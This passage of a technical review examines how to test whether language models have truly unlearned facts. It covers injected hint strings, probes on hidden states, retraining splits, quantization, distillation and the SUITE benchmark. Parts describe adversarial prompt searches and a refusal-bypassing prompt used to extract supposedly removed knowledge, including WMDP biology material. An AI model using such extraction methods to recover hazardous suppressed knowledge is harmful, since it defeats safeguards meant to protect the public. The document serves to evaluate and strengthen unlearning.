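A wrong answer is more informative here. A model that has only lost the fact should be able to read "Bridget Bishop" in the prompt and repeat it. If it replies "No idea" but repeats other supplied facts, it is reacting to the subject, as a model trained to refuse would. Its earlier failures are then much weaker evidence that it has lost the fact, though this doesn't prove that the name is still in the weights. A developer who wants to prevent any use of the knowledge may welcome such a refusal, but one who has promised only to remove the fact should not count it as a success.

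In a long conversation, the answer may have appeared many messages earlier. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses a design that would help check for this. It asks the same final question after three different histories: one with the original question and the model's earlier correct answer, one with the question followed only by "I have noted the question," and one that is empty. If the model does better after its own correct answer than after the neutral acknowledgement, the visible answer is the likely reason. Singh and colleagues tested only single questions and left multi-turn conversations to future work.

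### How much information a prompt adds

Search algorithms can find strings that supply answers without looking like hints, which Feng and colleagues call information injection. In their experiment with a Llama model overfitted on WMDP's biology questions, the search used only seven questions, so any answers in the string probably came from the overfitted model.

The string raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy by 13.9 points, but injected answers may not account for the whole rise. The ordinary model already knew some of the material, and a well-chosen string might help it use that knowledge or handle the multiple-choice format. To separate these effects, an experimenter could run the same search on a model without the extra training and measure how much the resulting string raises the score. The original experiment still shows that a rise after such a search doesn't establish that an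 unlearned model kept the answers.

Feng and colleagues draw two principles from their work. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They recommend that testers set and publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may supply. One measure is the number of bits the added text could hold, as in their estimate for the hundred-token string.

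This is an upper limit, and ordinary text usually supplies far less. Three randomly drawn retain pairs may contain 60 tokens and still reveal nothing about Bridget Bishop, because nobody used her name to choose them. The risk comes from selecting text according to whether it produces the right answer, since picking the best of K prompts for a question can supply up to log₂ K bits about that answer. The worst-case score does this on a small scale. It counts a fact as revealed if any of thirty versions works, which supplies up to 4.9 bits, the same advantage as the extra chances to guess.

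A memorisation measure called the adversarial compression ratio uses the same idea. It divides the length of a target text by the length of the shortest added string that makes the model produce it exactly. A ratio above 1 means the string is shorter than the text, so it can't contain the whole text. Feng and colleagues applied the measure to answers written out in full. On biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. On chemistry questions, which neither model had unlearned, the median was 1.67 both for the original model and after RMU.

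They suggest treating a high ratio after unlearning as strong evidence of failure and a low one as inconclusive. The measure suits long passages better than short facts. If "Paris" is a single token, no added string can be shorter than the answer, so the ratio can't exceed 1 however well the model remembers it.

Their second principle is downstream task awareness, which means testing a model in the ways that people will use it. They searched for short strings that made models answer correctly in three formats, with different results:

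- When the model had to give the right letter a higher probability than the other three, unlearning reduced the success rate only slightly.
- When the right letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both RMU and NPO reduced it greatly.
- When the model had to write the answer out, RMU reduced the success rate and NPO tended to increase it.

For written answers, the conclusion also depends on the measure. NPO lowered the median compression ratio, which suggests that the answers had become harder to extract, but its success rate suggests the opposite. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage separately for each format. For a chatbot, written answers deserve the most weight, because users rarely see the probabilities of the four answer letters.

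### Giving a reference model the same hints

The tester gives the same hints to a reference model to find out how many right answers come from the hints. Suppose that an unlearned model answers 30% of questions correctly with hints and a reference model answers 22%. Only the 8-point difference suggests retained knowledge. The table adds invented results for the other kinds of text.

| Text before the question | Unlearned model | Reference model | Difference |
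|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Three retain pairs | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Topic hint | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| The fact itself | 96% | 97% | −1 point |

The hint gives no more evidence than the retain pairs that the unlearned model still holds the fact, because a model that never learned the fact can use the hint too. The hint looks three times as revealing as the retain pairs if we look only at the unlearned model's results.

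The reference model also shows how much a hint reveals. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 1% without the hint and 22% with it, the hint has supplied log₂(22) ≈ 4.5 bits of information about the answer. For ordinary hints, this is a better measure than the number of tokens.

The 8 points aren't quite the share of facts that the model has kept. If it answers every fact it still holds and guesses the others as well as the reference model does, it holds a share k that satisfies:

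k + (1 − k) × 0.22 = 0.30

This gives a k of about 10%. A small test could produce an 8-point gap by chance. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 20 points with 100 questions per model, and from 4 to 12 points with 1,000.

The comparison can also miss facts the model still holds. An unlearned model that often refuses will benefit less from hints than the reference model. If hints alone would raise its score to only 11%, a score of 30% means it holds about 21% of the facts, twice the earlier estimate. To check for this, the tester can write the same kind of hints for retained or invented facts and see how well the unlearned model uses them.

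The same control works for strings found by search. The tester runs the search separately on the unlearned model and the reference model, with the same length limit and number of attempts. If the reference model also reaches 50%, a score of 50% from the unlearned model shows only that the search is powerful.

On TOFU, Yüce and colleagues compare their unlearned models with the original but not with a copy trained without the forget set. Their own method lowered the combined score on the largest forget set from 99.5% to 4.8%. A model that never learned the facts would probably score higher by guessing on the yes-or-no questions. The low score may therefore reflect avoidance as much as forgetting.

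### When there is no reference model

For most facts from a model's original training, no reference model exists. The safest approach is to add text that reveals nothing about the fact, such as retain pairs from distant subjects, and ask questions whose answers are very hard to guess. The guessing rate should then stay close to zero with or without the added text, so comparison with a reference model is less necessary.

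If a test has to include hints, people who don't know the fact can stand in for the reference model. The tester shows them the hint and the question and counts how often they guess the answer. Their score is likely to be too low, because they may lack background knowledge that a language model would use. The tester could instead use a smaller model that fails the plain question, but that model may have partly learned the fact and be able to recall it with the hint. Its score would then overstate the guessing rate, and the test would understate what the unlearned model has kept.

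As a further check, the tester can replace the hint with one of the same length for a different question. If the unlearned model does just as well, the content of the original hint wasn't responsible for its performance. The tester can also make the hint false, for example by giving the wrong first letter. If the model then produces a wrong name beginning with that letter, it is probably following the hint. If it still answers "Bridget Bishop", it must have got the name from somewhere else. This answer is much stronger evidence of retained knowledge than the same answer after a true hint, because the false hint doesn't point to her.

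## Evidence from activations and further training

Prompts show only what a model outputs. A model may fail thirty versions of the question about the first execution at Salem, along with every reverse and multi-hop question, and still give the name in reply to a prompt that nobody tried. Two models can also give the same replies throughout a test although only one of them contains the fact. A tester with access to the weights can also check whether the activations encode the fact and whether further training brings it back.

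### How a fact can be present but never reach the output

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix to give every token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose one direction in the activations distinguishes Bridget Bishop from other possible answers. If unlearning changes the matrix so that movement in this direction raises or lowers every score equally, the probabilities no longer depend on that direction, although the activations still encode the name.

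Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, turn this idea into a theorem. (The paper by Wei and colleagues on supporting facts opens its title with the same question, but it is a different work.) Let S be the answer, C the prompt and any text generated so far, R the final activations and Z the next token. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Under some simplifying assumptions:

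I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ × log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here μ is the average position of the activations along the chosen direction for each answer, Var(μ) and N(μ) both measure how widely these averages spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise. The number ε measures how unequally movement in that direction affects the token scores. If ε is zero, the output carries no information about the answer from this direction, but the activations can still carry a great deal because the second line doesn't contain ε.

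The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that it happens in any particular unlearned model. The two lines also measure slightly different things, because only the first holds the prompt fixed. Activations that encode only which question the user asked carry information about the answer, since each question has its own answer. A model that had never learned the fact would have such activations too. The same problem affects experiments that try to read facts from activations.

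### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains on a model's activations without changing the model. For a question with four options, a linear probe takes the activations at one layer, computes a weighted sum for each option and picks the option with the highest sum. The tester trains the probe on some questions and scores it on others. If it does well on the new questions, the activations contain something that separates right answers from wrong ones. The classifiers in the Harry Potter audit were probes of this type.

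In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to check ELM, their method for erasing a whole concept. They tested models on multiple-choice questions about biological and cyber weapons. Probe accuracy stayed low at every layer after ELM and RMU, but it stayed higher after RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material, especially on the cyber questions.

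"Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models" also measured the size of the activations. When the model read texts about the knowledge to be removed, both ELM and RMU produced abnormal activations in the early layers. The sizes returned to normal in the middle layers after ELM but stayed abnormal through all the layers after RMU. A probe may therefore fail on an RMU model because the activations are disrupted, even if the fact is still stored. That explanation is less likely for ELM, though activations of normal size can still have abnormal content.

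A low probe score is weak evidence that a fact has been removed. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that linear probes fail on RMU models even though suitable prompts can still bring out the knowledge. A probe reads the activations that one prompt produces, and the weights may contain facts that this prompt doesn't activate.

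### The hidden-state study

Reisizadeh and colleagues use a more powerful probe that writes out an answer instead of choosing from a list. Each layer's probe starts as a copy of the unlearned model's final matrix. They train it on 80% of the forget questions to produce the right answers from that layer's activations, then test it on the other 20%.

They did this on three benchmarks, using a small Llama 3.2 model for TOFU, Llama 2 7B for the news part of MUSE, and Zephyr 7B for the biology part of WMDP. The unlearning methods included NPO and a simplified version of it on all three, GradDiff on MUSE and WMDP, and RMU on TOFU and WMDP.

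On TOFU, almost all the methods leaked more from the hidden layers than from the output. The gap was largest when models continued news articles from MUSE. NPO had cut the word overlap with the real text from 56.3% to 0.3%, and two related methods had cut it to zero, but the probes still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. On WMDP, the judge scored the outputs of three methods near zero, but the probes recovered substantial content. RMU had seemed to forget the most on the multiple-choice version, where its accuracy was 31.2% and NPO's was 42.5%, yet it leaked much more than NPO to the probes that wrote out their answers.

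One published example is a question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answers 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gives the correct answer, 2005. However, a model that had never seen the article could work out the year from the couple's widely reported civil partnership in December 2005, which weakens the example as evidence that the model retained the fact.

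The study also introduces PARS, which trains a model so that probes at several layers fail. In the results table, leakage is 73.7% for PARS and 84.3% for the original model, a cut of about 13%, and the PARS-trained model still answers 13.0% of the forget questions correctly in single replies. These results fall well short of the introduction's claims of perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% cut in leakage over 64 samples. As with training on paraphrases, a developer who has trained a model against probes needs a different test, such as probes at other layers or further training.

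### Whether the probe learned the answer itself

The main objection to any probe is that it is trained on correct answers, so it may have learned from them the knowledge it seems to find in the model. Larger probes can learn more this way. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 activations per layer, a linear probe that chooses among four options has about 16,000 weights, while one that chooses among 32,000 tokens has about 131 million.

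Testing a probe on held-out questions prevents it from repeating memorised answers, but it can still learn patterns that help it guess. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. If a random 20% of the questions are held out, the probe trains on about 16 questions about each author and is tested on the other four. It may learn from the 16 that an author is Chilean and writes crime novels, which makes the remaining answers easier to guess. The MUSE test has only 100 questions, so holding out 20% leaves a small sample of 20 for testing the probe.

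Control tasks measure how much a probe can do without the fact:

- The tester shuffles the answers among the questions and trains an identical probe. Any score it gets on held-out questions comes from common answers and lucky guesses.
- The tester trains the probe on retain questions only, then applies it to forget questions. This probe can learn how the model encodes answers in general, but nobody has told it anything about the forgotten subjects.
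- The tester trains an identical probe on a reference model that never learned the facts.

The reference model is the most informative control, because its activations encode the questions as well as the unlearned model's do. Suppose a probe answers 40% of held-out questions from the unlearned model's activations, 5% with shuffled answers and 30% from the reference model's activations. With only the shuffled-answer control, the unlearned model would seem to have kept a third of the facts, but the probe does only 10 points better on it than on the reference model, and only that difference suggests retained knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such controls, although TOFU makes it easy to train a reference model. Their results are therefore a reason to suspect these methods, but they don't show how much of what the probes recovered came from the models.

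Even a sound probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, gives an example with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in the older language model BERT. Probes read parts of speech best from the earlier layers. But erasing this information one layer at a time changed the model's predictions little until layer 8 and most at layer 11. This difference matters a lot to a developer who wants to know why a model fails, but less for a claim of conceptual removal, because a fact that can be read from the activations is still there whether or not the model uses it.

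### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning is a more direct test, in which the tester trains the unlearned model further and checks whether the lost facts return. But if the training data contains those facts, the model may learn them again. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models on part of the MUSE forget set and then tested them on all of it. The GradDiff model's verbatim overlap rose from 22.5% to 73.2%, above the original model's 56.3%, so the extra training must have taught it some of the text.

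Deeb and Roger solved this problem by splitting the facts. The developer unlearns all of them, then the tester retrains the model on 80% and tests it on the other 20%. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out the held-out ones from the rest. If the retrained model recalls the held-out facts, they must still have been in its weights. The idea is that unlearning often teaches the model a general habit of withholding answers, and retraining on some facts can undo that habit for all of them.

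Their underlying definition of removal is stricter than any test of answers. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the date only if the weights afterwards would be the same, apart from random variation, whichever year was correct. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

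where Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and four-option questions on the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge and dangerous knowledge. Each held-out set had 157 questions. The models unlearned the facts from ordinary prose, so the questions also tested them in a new format. The score was the recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

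For facts from the original training, the rate was above 88% for all three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. This was strong evidence in 2024 that the usual methods hid facts instead of removing them. The result held even when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%.

Like the forgetting rate, the recovery rate is flawed because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70%, a model that has lost everything and guesses among four options still gets a recovery rate of 36%. Recovery is still very high after correcting for guessing, since a rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, or 81% of the original model's lead over guessing.

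Two controls make the result more convincing. In one, the researchers took a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays, trained it on most of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was at most 31.2%, so the training taught it little about the held-out birthdays. In the other, they built a model known to hide facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to some of them by changing only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on the others brought it back to 83%.

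On the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in extra training, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35%, close to the rate expected from guessing, for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. A benchmark such as TOFU, which trains a model on invented facts just before the test, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts like the capital of France.

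A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts would not recover the others. The test also doesn't suit broad skills such as programming, because they don't divide into independent facts.

### Methods that resist retraining

Newer methods do much better on the split test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. They split the activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Directions with little variation changed less, but retraining also reversed less of that change.

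Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that retraining reverses as roughly:

1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variation along the direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If c × σ² × T is 3 for one direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, it reverses only 3%. They therefore designed an addition to existing methods, MCU, that leaves out the high-variation directions when it computes the unlearning loss.

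The table compares RMU with the paper's strongest combination, which starts with a method that disrupts the outputs of certain layers and adds MCU and an earlier technique for filtering training updates. It shows accuracy on held-out four-option questions, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Questions | Original | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after | Strongest combination, before | Strongest combination, after |
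|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biological weapons | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

After RMU, retraining restored about 91% of the original model's lead over random guessing on the cyber questions, but after the strongest combination it restored only about 20%. General damage doesn't explain the difference, since that combination lowered the MMLU score only from 65.1% to 64.7%, while RMU lowered it to 52.8%.

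These are some of the best results for any unlearning method on this test, but they don't establish that the model has lost the facts. The theory explains why retraining reverses certain changes slowly, but slow recovery could mean that the facts are harder to reach rather than absent. The scores after retraining are also a few points above 25% on two of the three sets. Giving a reference model the same retraining would show whether practice with the question format could account for those points.

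To avoid teaching the model the forgotten facts, Singh and colleagues retrained it on the retain set, which doesn't contain them. After this retraining, forget accuracy was 23% if the model had first undergone 200 steps of unlearning with JensUn, and 3% if it had undergone 400. The shorter run alone would suggest that JensUn mostly hides facts for a while, and the longer one that it nearly removes them. The longer run may have removed more, or it may have trained a refusal that is harder to undo. Retraining on part of the forget set revealed little or nothing about the rest.

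### Lower precision and the limits of prompts

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can accidentally undo unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantization then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which lower precision brought back knowledge after several unlearning methods. Models unlearned with JensUn showed little or none of the targeted knowledge at 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

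Quantization doesn't always undo unlearning, and neither do prompts. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, unlearn abstracts of scientific papers and computer code in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then tried to recover it in several ways:

| Attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
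|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03% |
| A prompt designed to bypass refusals | 0.03% |
| Further training on the forget set | 78.21% |

A tester with only the first four results would have seen nothing but failures. Those failures are weak evidence of removal, however, because gradient ascent had severely damaged the model. In a slightly milder run, it also reduced accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%.

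The training data in the last experiment was the forget set itself, so the training could have taught the model the facts again. The researchers repeated the experiment with other data to rule this out. The columns show the amount of training data as a share of the forget set's size.

| Training data | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Retain set | 0.1% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
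| Unrelated text | 0.0% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text can't have taught the model the abstracts, so most of its earlier ability must have survived in the weights. But accuracy on abstracts and code depends partly on general skill with such text, so a model that had never seen these examples would still get some of it right. Without such a reference model, we can't tell how much of the 65.7% reflects the forgotten texts. The experiment shows that a collapsed model can recover, but not that it kept individual facts.

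Xu and colleagues also measured how far the average activations had moved from those of the original model, to see whether this distance could predict recovery. With much more aggressive unlearning, the activations moved about four times as far as in the experiment above, and further training on the forget set restored accuracy to only 2.1%. But distances aren't comparable between models. Yi-6B recovered from a distance of 32, while a Llama model at 34 did not.

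Those permanent losses also destroyed the model's other abilities. A method that changes only the most influential weights came closer to removing only the targeted knowledge. It reduced accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and later training on unrelated text raised that accuracy only to 31.5%. After that training, accuracy on the retain set was 53.5%, 12 points below the original model's. The researchers describe the loss only as seemingly irreversible because they didn't retrain this model on any of the forget set.

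### The same outputs from different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that outputs aren't enough to show whether a model has forgotten something. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The researchers trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. Because the second model had never learned Korean, its outputs were what perfect unlearning should produce.

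They then used it to teach two students, the model that knew Korean and one that started from random weights. They trained both students until their outputs nearly matched the teacher's on English and Korean text. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean.

The student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the teacher did, while the student with random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The results were similar when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division, and at every training speed the researchers tried.

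This result affects more than question-and-answer tests. Both students would do well on a comparison of probabilities like TOFU's forget quality, although one still had a large head start in Korean. A tester who applied Yoon and colleagues' proposed standard for unlearning, approximate indistinguishability from a retrained model, would also miss this difference if they judged by outputs alone. The match was close but not exact and covered only samples of English and Korean text, so some unusual prompt might still have separated the students, but a tester wouldn't know in advance which one to try.

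Distilling an unlearned model into a student with random weights may also make the unlearning last. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning methods, including GradDiff and RMU, and then distilled the resulting model into such a student. The student picked up the skills the teacher still showed but relearned the forgotten ones much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

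Distilling into a new model takes a lot of compute, so they also tried partially damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. More damage made relearning slower, but the repair then took more compute. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as robust as one retrained on filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much compute. The method did less well on WMDP, where it lowered the MMLU score by about 5% and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general quality.

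### Related skills or the stored fact

Fast relearning doesn't necessarily mean that the fact survived. A model with detailed information about the Salem trials can learn the name of the first person executed more quickly than a model with no information about Salem, even if neither has the name. Similarly, the student in the Korean experiment may have lost its Korean vocabulary but kept a general ability to process Korean characters, which would help it relearn the language. Leaving that ability in place is a failure if the developer promised to remove the whole skill, but not if the promise was to remove a single fact.

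The split test largely answers the objection, because a model can't use general skill to pick the right year from four plausible ones if it was never taught the answer. The test is stronger when the answers can't be inferred from background knowledge. Someone who knows twentieth-century history well can narrow down the date of an event without remembering it, but can't do the same for a random birthday.

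The time a model needs to relearn a single fact means little on its own. Another control, based on the definition with the two founding dates, is to compare that time with the time needed to learn a false alternative. The tester teaches one copy of the unlearned model that Bridget Bishop was the first person executed at Salem, and another copy that it was Rebecca Nurse, who was hanged a month later. Knowledge of the trials should help both copies about equally. If the true versions take clearly less training on average, across many facts with randomly chosen alternatives, the model has probably kept something specific to the right answers.

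### When this evidence is needed

Evidence from further training matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because other people can then train the model. Xiao and colleagues cite findings that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. A developer who claims to have removed a fact from a published model should therefore run a split test, retrain the model on unrelated data, and test it at the lower precisions that people commonly use.

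A company that keeps the weights on its own servers may need less evidence than one that publishes them, because thorough prompt tests with repeated sampling cover most of what its customers can do. It still has to test the version it runs, including any quantization, and repeat the tests whenever it trains the model further. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it needs evidence closer to what a developer who publishes the weights would need. If it has promised to delete somebody's data rather than to stop repeating it, it matters whether the weights still contain the data, even when no customer can access them.

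## All the tests on one topic: the Challenger disaster

Most of the evidence so far comes from separate studies with different facts, models and scores. In July 2026, Peleg and colleagues used rewordings, reverse questions, indirect questions and priming to test the same 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Their results show which of these tests an unlearned model passes and which it fails.

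### How SUITE works

Their benchmark, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), also covers the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to draw up 25 facts, then checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Five facts define the event, such as its date, and twenty are details, such as the launch pad. SUITE includes direct, reversed and indirect questions about every fact. The earlier pair of questions about the shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds is from SUITE.

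An indirect question describes the topic without naming it: "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" The model has to work out which disaster is meant and then recall the number, so this is a short multi-hop question with the forgotten fact as the last step. SUITE has no questions that use the forgotten fact as a step towards another answer.

Gemini wrote ten rewordings and five fill-in-the-blank versions of each test question. The model receives each version twice, once alone and once after three retain questions with their answers, for about 90 prompts per fact. A fact counts as forgotten only if no reply reveals it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training versions, so they differ in style from the test versions. Indirect questions appear only in the test.

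The judge, a Qwen model, counts both refusals and gibberish as forgetting. It counts a partial answer as a leak if the answer would be hard to guess from the question. For example, "solid rocket booster" is a leak when the full answer is "Right Solid Rocket Booster", unless the question already contains those words.

The retain questions fall into 16 tiers, ordered by their distance from the topic. Tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle *Challenger*, tier 1 the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, and tier 15 the International Space Station. Some further questions have the same form as a forget question, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Others use a word from the topic in another sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor.

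### Training on direct questions only

In the first experiment, Peleg and colleagues followed the design of LPF (which they call LKF, its earlier name) and trained Llama-3.2-3B only on direct questions. The retain set covered five neighbouring topics, including the *Columbia* disaster and Apollo 13, but no other facts about *Challenger*. Two of the six methods are new here. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn++ is the researchers' own successor to JensUn.

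The table gives worst-case scores, the percentage of the 25 facts that at least one version revealed. The last column gives average accuracy on all the retain questions.

| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any version | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 23.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 45.7 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 40.8 |
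| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 46.9 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 47.1 |

After RMU, the model revealed one fact in response to direct questions, 20 once the test included indirect ones, and all 25 when the questions were reversed. The direct questions alone show paraphrase resistance for 24 facts. The indirect questions rule out conceptual removal for 19 of those, because the model gave specific answers it had not given before. Even paraphrase resistance is a generous label for those 19 facts, because "the disaster of January 1986" is almost another name for the *Challenger* disaster. A tester who counts it as a rewording would credit RMU with at most surface suppression on them.

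Peleg and colleagues also asked the RMU-trained model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", and it replied with gibberish to all ten. When they wrote the word in lowercase, it gave plausible answers. For example, it produced disconnected words when asked which American company makes the Challenger muscle car, but correctly answered "Dodge" when the question said "challenger". The model had apparently learned to produce gibberish in response to the capitalised word. That would explain all three of RMU's scores, because direct questions contain that word and indirect and reverse questions don't.

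After NPO, the model revealed four facts when asked directly, seven when indirect questions were included, and 23 when asked in reverse. The four facts that came out under rewording have at most surface suppression, and the other 21 have paraphrase resistance. The reverse score is weak evidence that the facts survived, because the reverse questions all share one answer that is easy to guess. The original model got all 25 right in reverse, although it could supply only 23 of the facts when asked for them. The three extra facts revealed by indirect questions are stronger evidence against removal. PDU's results follow the same pattern.

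JensUn++ revealed no facts when asked direct or indirect questions, and one when asked reversed questions. This is evidence that rephrasing the questions doesn't recover the 23 facts the original model could supply. The model could have guessed the one reverse answer, so that answer doesn't establish whether the facts are still there.

GradDiff also has low scores in every column, but these are weaker evidence of forgetting because the model got worse at unrelated questions too. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 64% on general knowledge and from 36% to 6% on questions that only copy the form of a forget question. A model that can no longer answer the question about Usain Bolt may fail the one about *Challenger* for the same reason.

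### Adding reverse questions to the training

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on the full SUITE training set, which includes the 25 reverse questions.

| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any version | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 45.2 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.1 |
| NPO | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 46.8 |
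| RMU | 8 | 68 | 96 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |

NPO's reverse score fell from 92% to 0%, while RMU's fell only from 100% to 96%. The strongest RMU setting the researchers tried still left a worst-case score of 76%, and it cut the model's MMLU score from 58.0% to 23.5%, which is roughly what guessing gives.

NPO's 0% on the reverse questions doesn't show that the model lost the facts. After this training, it still revealed two of them when asked directly, so it held at least those two while failing their reverse questions. A simple explanation is that all 25 reverse questions have the same answer. A model can score 0% just by no longer saying "Challenger" when a prompt describes a shuttle disaster, without any change to what it knows about launch pads or seconds.

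The comparison also changes several things at once. The full training set adds the reverse questions and a much wider retain set, and the researchers chose new settings for each method. The reverse questions are the most likely cause of NPO's drop, but the researchers didn't test adding them alone.

The drop also did not extend to every topic. In a later run, the researchers used the same kind of training data to unlearn all four topics, one after another. At the end, NPO's reverse score was 0% for *Challenger* but 80% for the Salem witch trials. GradDiff scored 72% on the Salem questions, and PDU scored 60%. A developer who trained on reverse questions and checked only *Challenger* would have wrongly concluded that this training blocks the reverse direction.

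### How JensUn++ learns to refuse

JensUn++ got the best results overall by teaching the model to refuse. To choose the wording, the researchers asked each original model questions that nobody could answer, such as the currency of the invented country Thalvoria, and used its usual reply as the target. For Llama, this was "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, JensUn++ works much as JensUn does.

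Its main addition is to practise refusing after the answer has begun. In half the training cases, the refusal starts at once. In the rest, the model sees the first i tokens of the true answer and has to refuse from there. If the answer has n tokens, the probability of switching after i of them is:

0.5 × (1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

For a three-token answer, the refusal starts immediately 50% of the time, after one token 27% of the time, after two 14% and after three 9%. The training also pushes the model towards the first word of the refusal at every position before the refusal starts.

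With this practice, the model revealed none of the *Challenger* facts in the test. Without it, the model revealed 48% of them, even though its training loss had fallen below one millionth, which means that it had learned the refusal almost perfectly on the training prompts.

This result could mean that training on partial answers weakens the model's knowledge of the fact, or that it teaches the model to refuse in more situations. Yoon and colleagues would choose the second explanation, since they classify refusal training as a change in when a model abstains. They also note that a model retrained without the data would still give some partly correct answers. A model that refuses every time can score lower than that retrained model, which makes it less like a model that really doesn't know the fact.

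Multiple-choice questions that don't allow a refusal can separate the readings. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* proposes such a check for models that also read images. The right answer should not consistently rank first or last among the options, since a consistent last place would also give it away. The second condition is hard to meet. The paper's own method brought one model's accuracy on the forget questions down to 1.7%, a score that guessing would produce only with about 60 options per question. SUITE includes no multiple-choice test of this kind, so nobody knows how JensUn++ would do on one.

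### What retraining brought back

SUITE's retraining test gives the best evidence on whether the facts survived. Peleg and colleagues trained the unlearned models on the retain set, which doesn't contain the forgotten facts, and then asked the questions again. On the *Challenger* questions alone, the worst-case score of JensUn++ rose from 0% to 16%, or four facts.

JensUn++ normally rescales the forget loss during training so that neither the forget set nor the retain set dominates the updates. A variant without this rescaling, trained at a higher learning rate, also scored 0% before retraining but scored 44% afterwards. Two models that both scored 0% on about 90 prompts per fact had therefore kept very different amounts of knowledge that retraining could easily recover.

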